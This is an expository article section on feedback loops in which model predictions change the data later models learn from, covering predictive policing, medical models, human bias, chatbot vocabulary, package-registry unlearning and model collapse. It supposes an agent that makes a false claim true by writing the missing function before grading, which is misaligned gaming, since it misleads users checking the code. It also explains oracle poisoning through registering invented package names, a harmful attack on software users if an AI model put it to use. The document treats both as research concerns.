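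People who respond to a model also change what anyone can learn afterwards. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions look right while the wider population makes them wrong. A software company risks something similar if it judges demand for a chatbot's invented feature from the users the chatbot sent. Those users came because they wanted the feature, and they may be quite unlike the company's other potential customers. Once the company builds the feature, it can no longer observe how many people would have wanted it without the chatbot.

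### Whether training could reward inventions that come true

The ordinary causes of hallucination are enough to explain all the known cases, without assuming that a chatbot learned its inventions might come true. But the coin example shows that a model can lower its error by changing the outcome it predicts, so it is reasonable to ask whether training could teach a language model to do that.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive to change the data *present* if doing so would improve the model's score. The incentive is *revealed* if training would teach a sufficiently capable model to act on it, and *hidden* if training would not. A model *pursues* the incentive if it changes the data. Ordinary training often leaves the incentive hidden because it adjusts the model to do better on the current example, without accounting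 for how today's prediction affects tomorrow's data.

They tested this with a simple task. A model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removed all uncertainty about the other number in the next.

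With ordinary training, the model almost never exploited the fact that predicting above 0.5 led to easier data. The researchers then kept the scoring rule the same but added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier data and higher scores, so they multiplied. In large populations, the models often learned to give up accuracy now in return for easier data later.

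The effect can appear without such competition between copies. In a second test, an agent played a game in which it lost half a point immediately for cooperating and gained a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the agent should never have cooperated. With a common algorithm called Q-learning, it cooperated in about 80–90% of its moves in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it often also received the point for cooperating in the round before. The algorithm wrongly credited that point to the current move.

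Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, and it also changed users' interests more. The researchers built this effect on interests into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change. But it does show that a training method can increase the change without anyone intending it.

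They tried to fix this by moving each model to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any change it made would benefit another model. The fix worked well in the two simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

Most stages of training give chatbots little or no incentive to invent things that people will build. In pretraining, the text is already fixed, so no answer can alter it. In post-training, a grader usually scores an answer long before anyone could respond to it. Even a grader who waited six months would seldom reward an invention, since people registered only about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's study over that time. Rival chatbots would also benefit, because once a feature exists, any chatbot that has learned about it can describe it correctly. Similarly, when Krueger's team moved the models around, the next model benefited.

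The incentive is stronger for agents, which can build things themselves. An agent might say that a program contains a certain function, find that it doesn't, and write the function before the grader runs the code. The agent has then made its false statement true within minutes, and training can reward it for that. Often this is what the user wanted. It is a problem if the user had asked what the program contained, perhaps to decide whether it was safe to use, and the agent changed the program to match its answer.

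Systems that select their own training data, like the router in Gao and colleagues' work, could lower their loss in another way, by choosing examples that are easy to predict. Gao's team was measuring uncertainty and did not test whether the router learned to do this, and Krueger and colleagues worked with models far smaller than today's chatbots. Their experiments are a good reason to test language models for such behaviour, but not evidence that any chatbot has learned it.

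A grader can remove much of the reward by checking each statement against the facts at the time the model made it. Churilov's count of invented packages followed this rule. Under the same rule, an agent would get no credit for a function it wrote after claiming the function already existed.

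## Measured feedback loops between models and people

Much of the theory of performative prediction relies on invented people, such as the simulated readers of Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. To demonstrate a real feedback loop, researchers have to show that people act on a model's output, that their actions change the data, and that the next model learns from the changed data. They have studied parts of this process in policing, medicine, judgement and language. Their evidence comes from field data on people's ordinary work and conversations, experiments in which researchers chose what each person saw, and simulations in which a computer also generated the people's behaviour.

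### Patrols that follow past patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, an early American product, divided a city into squares 500 feet wide. Each recorded crime raised the predicted risk in its square for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

Police record more crime in the places they patrol, so predictive policing software trained on their records can learn where officers have been rather than where crime happens. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in a simulation by running PredPol's algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. According to Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although health surveys suggested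 that people used drugs in many parts of the city. When the simulated officers found more crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm recommended those areas even more strongly.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that any biased records would cause the same problem. That is true in principle, but the size of the problem depends on the crime. A burglary victim may well call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, while drug possession often goes unrecorded unless an officer finds it.

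### Two districts in an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the feedback loop mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

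Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and the urn starts with one ball for each. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the next patrol goes to A with probability 2/3. Finding a second crime in A raises this to 3/4, and a third raises it to 4/5. The chance that the first three crimes found are all in A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. If the officer chose districts by tossing a coin, it would be 1/8.

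The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value set by early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The officer could patrol for years without learning that the districts are the same.

If the districts differ even slightly, the urn drifts towards one of them. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime and should get the same share of the patrols. The table shows a simplified version, in which a department makes 1,000 patrols per round and divides them according to the crimes it found in the previous round.

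| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 27.8 | 79.4 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8.4 | 100.7 |

The division of patrols is right in the second round, but the department then counts B's extra patrols as evidence of extra crime. The mix in the urn changes more slowly because the old balls stay in it. Even so, Ensign and colleagues proved that every patrol eventually goes to B.

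The paper also simulates the urn with estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded incidents. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Crimes that residents report make a large difference because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports match the true crime rates and make up half the data, the paper's formula gives that district about 60% of the patrols, which is still too many but far from a runaway loop.

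Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to leave some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the model's data. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the department leaves out 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulations, this brought each district's share of patrols close to the correct one. The remedy depends on patrols finding crime at the true rate, which real officers may not do.

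### What happened when police used PredPol

The Los Angeles police tested the algorithm in a field experiment between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later examined the arrests from the experiment.

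The researchers found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on days when the algorithm was used, but those squares also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

PredPol's founders conducted this research, according to the American news outlet The Markup (2021). The result is reassuring about the choice between software and analysts, but the analysts' maps may also have been biased. It is also weak evidence about feedback loops, because the researchers did not track the algorithm's later predictions. The algorithm was trained on reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so its data did not include the extra arrests. A system trained on arrests would have counted the doubling in arrests as more crime.

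*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), by journalists at The Markup, reported another null result in field data. It analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to police in 38 places. Nearly everywhere, neighbourhoods with more white residents received fewer predictions. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest records, the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there at the time. This is weak evidence against a loop because all but one agency withheld the data needed to tell whether officers had followed the predictions.

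The clearest field evidence that predictions change later data comes from an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its daytime maps. The software kept calculating the old maps but stopped sending them to officers. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) could therefore compare squares on the officers' maps with similar squares marked only on the undelivered maps.

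Marking a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, or nearly 30%. It also increased calls about gunshots by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 squares, compared with an average of 0.49. The algorithm used both kinds of record, so the patrols were pushing its future predictions in opposite directions. Fewer robberies and car thefts would lower a square's predicted risk and send officers elsewhere, while more calls about gunshots would raise the risk and bring them back.

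Jabri had no data on where patrols went and did not measure the effect on later maps. The patrols also affected people unequally. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the marked squares, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally.

In 2013, Chicago's police drew up a list of people at the highest estimated risk of gun violence and referred them to local commanders for preventive help. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that police were more likely to arrest someone for a shooting if that person was on the list. It suggests that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects. If so, the list led to some of the arrests that would later seem to confirm its predictions.

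PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, and some departments have stopped using it, but researchers are still simulating the feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. The simulation did not measure how real officers and residents would respond.

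### A medical model that improves by doing harm

Doctors sometimes give a burdensome treatment only to patients who seem likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre uses a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live for another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

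Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each type of tumour, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those predicted to do well | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates patients with different outcomes. It is the probability that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more.

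Another common check, calibration, would reveal the change, because the model still predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. The centre might respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would correctly predict 30%, pass the calibration check and still recommend against treatment, so it would be performatively stable. Patients would continue to die because they were not treated, and all the recent data would seem to support the decision not to treat them.

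Van Amsterdam's team also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Such a model was therefore no use for deciding on treatment. A model's accuracy can also drop because its predictions helped patients. When doctors give a preventive drug to people the model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate.

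A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model is helping. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients predicted to do well, a rising AUC means harm under the paper's assumptions. If it used to treat nobody, the same rise means the treatment is helping. Comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model would avoid this problem.

The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. None of this is field data, so it does not show how often hospitals have harmed patients this way. But the setting is realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to do badly.

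*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), contrasts two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care, which prevents the return. Whether a feedback loop confirms or defeats a prediction depends on how people respond to the prediction.

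### Learning a system's bias

Experiments can measure more directly how people change after using a biased system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In the first, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on their 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

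The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the true answer is hard to learn, a model can improve its score by favouring the more common label. The researchers confirmed this by training the model on completely random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

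Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased model. They gave their own answer first, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. Working alone beforehand, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, they chose it in 56.3% of their first answers on average, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. By the last block of trials, the figure was 61.4%. They could not have been copying the model's answer, since they gave their first answer on each trial before seeing it.

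Three more groups of 50 helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from a machine.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | A model | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Biased model | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | A model | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

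People corrected themselves when they worked alone. The participants who later used the biased model started with a slight bias towards "more sad". This bias disappeared after the first block of practice and came back only when they saw the model's answers.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were travelling to the right. One program overstated the figure by about 25 points. After working with it, participants' own overstatement rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations), a small part of the program's error. Another 50 people, who worked with this program for longer, came to overstate the figure by 5 points. Working with an accurate program cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two programs' influences were equally strong.

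The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photographs of financial managers, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. In each of two rounds, 100 people viewed sets of six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between the rounds, some of them saw the Stable Diffusion images and the others saw abstract patterns. Those who saw the images chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. The other group's choices didn't change significantly.

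Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long any of these effects last. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute reported in 2023 that people who had worked with a biased system on a simulated medical task kept making its errors after its advice stopped. This persistence matters for a feedback loop because people's unaided answers may later become training data. Glickman and Sharot's experiments cover only one pass from people to a model and back to people, because they did not train a second model on the more biased answers.

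### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Language offers field data on a much larger scale. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". These words soon became more common in scientific writing, but that could mean that authors were pasting in ChatGPT's text. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared more than 30,000 papers from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Words in a chatbot's style had become more frequent in both, although the effect on talks was only beginning to appear. Conference speakers often work from prepared text, so this does not prove that they had absorbed the words.

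Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the words in conversation. They transcribed podcasts published from 2017 to April 2026 and kept 824,634 episodes that seemed unscripted. Each episode had to include an exchange between at least two speakers, and a program the researchers had trained had to classify the speech as spontaneous, based on signs such as hesitations and repetitions.

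To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and left out close synonyms of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts. A sample of podcasts on all subjects showed a weak rise of 9%, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

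Several checks make other explanations less likely:

- **Chance.** The researchers repeated the calculation for the comparison words. Few of them departed from their estimates as much as "delve" did.
- **A trend that had already begun.** They moved the supposed release date to 28 earlier months, and the words that ChatGPT favoured most showed no rise at any of them.
- **A few talkative hosts.** Removing the podcasts that used "delve" most hardly changed the result.
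- **Better transcription.** YouTube's transcripts began to contain far more "um"s in 2020, probably because the site had changed its software. Yakura's team avoided this problem by transcribing every podcast with the same program.

The effect also extended to other words. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The other eight became less common, two of them by a statistically credible amount.

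An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The chatbot's word was chosen at random for each person, so earlier habits can't explain the difference. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

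The podcast result is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak, but podcast hosts are not typical speakers, and they may have picked up many of the words from other people's writing. In the experiment, participants took the test only a few minutes after the game.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology, and 35% below it in the sample of all subjects. By then, journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have begun to avoid it. OpenAI's later models also used it much less. The study can't separate these two possible causes. Less notorious words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

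### How strong each link is

| Area | People respond to the output | Their response changes the data | The next model changes as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Field data, though mostly without records of patrols | Field data on crime, calls and arrests | Simulation and mathematical proof |
| Medicine | Assumed | Mathematical proof and simulation | Assumed |
| Judgement | Experiments | Experiments | Not tested |
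| Language | An experiment, supported by field data | Field data from podcasts | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for the first link because researchers can randomly assign what people see. It is weakest for the last link, since none of these studies measured how a deployed model's influence on people affected the training of its successor. A model can learn and exaggerate people's biases, as the one trained on the sad and happy faces did, but that model learned from people who had not yet been exposed to it.

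The robberies Jabri studied and the decline of "delve" are also reasons not to assume that a loop will keep growing. In both cases, something counteracted the model's influence. Patrols prevented some of the crimes that would have brought them back, and people learned to recognise "delve" as a word chatbots overuse. There is no similar check when a patient never receives radiotherapy, because nobody sees how long that patient would have lived with it.

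## What adopted errors do to later training and oversight

Developers find a model's errors by comparing its answers with a record, such as a package registry or an index of papers. If people have since made an error true, the record is right, but later checks won't reveal that the model was originally wrong. If people have only recorded the error as true, the record is wrong and a false answer will pass the check.

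A tester who today graded ChatGPT's early answers about Soundslice would mark them correct, because the site now has the importer. The tester could fix the grade by checking whether the answers came before the importer. Dates would not help a tester who found *Marriage of Twigg* in a signed court order, because the case did not exist when the lawyer cited it and still doesn't. That tester would need a more reliable record of cases than the order.

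### Grading old answers against today's registry

Churilov's study of invented package names shows how much the dates matter. Churilov collected names from answers that five models gave in April 2026 and, after discarding strings that could not be package names, had 2,464 to look up. How many of these count as invented depends on which records are used.

| Records used for grading | Names counted as invented | Main weakness |
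|---|---|---|
| Package lists from 2025 | 2,464 | Counts 161 real packages that people had published before the models named them |
| Registries in November 2026, ignoring dates | 2,257 | Misses 25 invented names that people registered afterwards |
| Registries in November 2026, judged by the date of each answer | 2,282 | Leaves 21 names undecided |

A grader working in November who ignored registration dates would score 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, as real. That error is small after about six months, but it would reach about 10% after five years if people kept registering names at the same rate. The 2026 models would then look more accurate than they were, and their successors would seem to have improved less than they had.

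In this sample, the outdated lists did more damage than the later registrations because they made 161 correct answers look wrong. A grader therefore needs to know what existed when the model answered, and neither an old list nor a fresh lookup shows that by itself.

The dates are easy to collect but imperfect. Churilov's two rounds of checks took 14,821 requests and about two and a half hours. npm records each package's creation date. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the earliest surviving upload, which is later than the package's actual creation if the owner has deleted older files. Malicious packages that a registry has removed may have no creation date.

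Dating a package also can't show why it existed before a model named it. Somebody may have registered the name in 2025 because an older model kept inventing it. A 2026 model that recommends the package would then be right that it exists, and the grader would see no sign that the name began as an error.

### Training with a registry as the judge

A wrong label does more harm in training than in grading, because it changes the next version of the model. Joseph Spracklen, who led the 2024 study of invented packages, has since worked on adaptive unlearning, a method that teaches a finished model to stop inventing packages. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses a saved copy of PyPI's index as an oracle, an outside source that a training or checking procedure consults to label an output valid or false.

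The method works as follows:

1. The model writes code for a set of programming requests and lists the packages the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in the saved index and labels it valid or invented.
3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented names less likely. It also holds the rest of the text close to what the model already writes, because an early version without this restraint damaged the model's coding.
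4. The program trains on the same answers several times before collecting new ones from the changed model. With a single pass over each batch, 13.8% of the names were still invented, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes.
5. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five batches, the model rewords it. This keeps the model from learning to avoid a mistake only when it sees one exact wording.

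In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. Reinforcing valid names alone left the rate at 12.1%, and suppressing invented names alone left it at 12.4%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the full method cut the rate from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding average fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

These are good results on a narrow test. The team trained on 20 requests chosen because they made the model invent packages, then tested on 40 rewordings of the same requests. The improvement therefore holds when the requests are reworded, but it may not carry over to new programming tasks.

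### How a registration reverses the training

An attacker can turn this method around by registering an invented name before the developer saves the index. Let p be the model's current probability of writing the name, and p₀ its probability before training. As long as the index lacks the name, training tries to reduce

log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β sets the strength of the suppression. With β = 1, this loss is 0.69 at the start and 0.10 once p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, so training drives the name out. If the index contains the name, training tries to reduce −log p instead. For a name with a starting probability of 0.2, that loss is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 if the probability rises to 0.9. The same program now teaches the model to recommend the attacker's package.

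Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that it would happen silently, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes an attacker's registration from a genuine one. They did not test such an attack, but one of their examples shows how far training can promote a name. For a request about Python web servers, the real package `uvicorn` went from almost never appearing to being nearly certain to appear. Training might promote a malicious package in the same way if it were labeled valid.

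Churilov's 1% registration rate suggests that few labels would flip by chance. But an attacker would choose names deliberately, and adaptive unlearning searches for the names a model keeps inventing, which are also the most useful ones for an attacker to register.

Training can also go wrong without an attacker. Somebody might publish a harmless package under a name the model invented, but the package might do something different from what the model claimed. The index shows only that the package exists, so training would reinforce a recommendation that doesn't work.

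A developer could use an index saved before the model's release, when nobody could have registered names in response to that model. However, training would then steer the model away from genuine packages published later. In Churilov's sample, the old lists mislabelled more than six times as many names as the live registries did. The old index may still be safer, because avoiding a new package is only a nuisance, whereas promoting malware can compromise users' computers.

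### Citation checkers that rely on contaminated databases

Spracklen's team suggests that adaptive unlearning could also use a bibliographic database as its oracle. Some of these databases already contain phantom references. Zhao and colleagues looked for works that Google Scholar listed because other papers had cited them, but that they could not trace to any real publication. The rate of such references had risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied. They warn that the build-up may begin to make hallucinated citations harder to detect, because authors and automatic checkers consult the same databases.

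Their own method, which accepts a title that several papers have cited, shows how this could happen. Suppose one paper cites a work that does not exist. The method finds no match and counts one suspect reference. If four more papers copy the citation, there are five false references, but the method may now accept all of them, which would lower its count from one to zero.

Five papers that cite the same work are good evidence of its existence only if their authors found it separately. If they copied the citation from each other, or got it from the same chatbot, the later citations add no evidence. A checker could require the work itself or a publisher's record of it, but it would then flag more real works that are not online.

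Zhao's team measured the growth of these entries, but not how many phantom references checkers have missed because of it. The team also notes that developers often train language models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn the false references directly. Even if every phantom reference were removed, some citations would still point to real works that do not support the claims they are cited for. This problem is harder, and checking whether a cited work exists cannot detect it.

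### Training on model output

Researchers have longer studied a related danger called model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2023 version of that work. Shumailov's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained a series of models on their predecessors' output. The later models' error on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also produced text that the first model would never have written.

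Rare facts are especially easy to lose. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, no later model in the series can learn it.

Common features can drift as well. Suppose each model learns only the average and spread of 100 numbers, then generates 100 new numbers for its successor. After t rounds, the expected squared error in the average is t/100 times the original variance. Sampling errors add up because later rounds don't correct earlier ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit.

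Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments usually discard the old data every round, while real developers tend to keep it. They proved that in a simple linear model, keeping all the data limits the total error. If new data replaces the old, each round adds as much error as the first model had. If the original data and all later output stay in the training set, round i adds at most 1/i² as much. If the developer discards the old data but generates more new data each round than the last, round i adds about 1/i as much.

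| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with growing amounts of output | Keep everything (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Tests on small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, fitted this pattern. Error rose from round to round when the data was replaced, but not when it was kept. For a model that generated faces, keeping the data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

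The "real" data in the language experiment were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping the original data stops later models from drifting away from that starting point, whether or not it was accurate.

Some of the disagreement since then is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. A model whose error rises and then levels off has collapsed under a definition that counts any increase, but not under one that requires the error to grow without limit. This helps reconcile Gerstgrasser's result with a proof, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the effect as a minimum error that additional data can't remove, which is compatible with the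 error also having an upper limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on all the accumulated data can be worse than one trained on real data alone.

Experiments closer to commercial practice are more encouraging. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When there was plenty of data, a mix of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones let a model reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training only on model-written textbook-style text gave worse results than training on ordinary web pages. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it doesn't show what happens when developers repeat the process.

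In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company Pleias and several universities trained small models entirely on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model, with about 600 million parameters, was trained on far less text than the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B but came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. The method expands each selected passage about 100 times, so one false sentence on Wikipedia could shape many training examples.

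Theory also suggests that the source matters more than whether a machine wrote the text. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse if the chain leads back to stable sources. However, a source can be stable even if its records are false.

Most of this research contrasts text from models with text from people, but adopted errors don't fit that division. The California order that cites *Twigg* is a genuine court document. A filter that removed all AI-written text would probably keep it, since a lawyer drafted it and a commissioner approved it. Older data wouldn't correct the error either, because court reports from before the lawsuit don't mention *Twigg* and so don't contradict it.

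### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a model's correct answer looks wrong because the record it is checked against contains an error. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with answers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, solved 49 of them. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

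A developer who trained a model on the original answer key would have penalised it for correct physics. But an outsider could mistake the correction for an adopted error if they saw only that a model contradicted the record and people then changed the record to match the model.

There are good reasons to believe the specialists, who had set the problems, knew the methods and could repeat the calculations. But the grading was not entirely independent of AI, because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. For two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, the team also widened the answer key to accept the choices it had seen in the models' answers. And if a model and a specialist made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to prompt anyone to check the answer again.

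Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale, reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which automatic graders had rejected answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 143 cases to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. Many of the faults are obvious. For example, one grader rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

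### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Physics doctoral students reviewed those 250 questions. For each one, they saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Showing them all this saves time, but it could also lead them towards the model's view. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's judgements moved towards those of a biased model after they saw its answers.

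The Yale study can't show how much the students relied on the AI, because none of them worked on these questions without seeing its output. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 140 (71%). Since both had seen the same AI review, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers would be. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

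Ansari and colleagues used a more independent method for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems. The official solutions were not public, so specialists solved the problems themselves and then compared the model's answers with their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the original, uncorrected problems, while the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on the full set of 70. The two figures cover different sets of problems, but a gap this large is good evidence that the reported score was much too low. The specialists could use AI tools, though they had to verify the results themselves, so their answers were not completely independent of models.

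The choice of questions to review can also favour a model, even when the reviewers are careful. The team took 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 of them in up to five attempts, and nobody reviewed those. The students reviewed the other 98, and the team removed 86 as faulty. As a result, the model had already passed 104 of the 116 remaining questions, or 90%. On this smaller set, its average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

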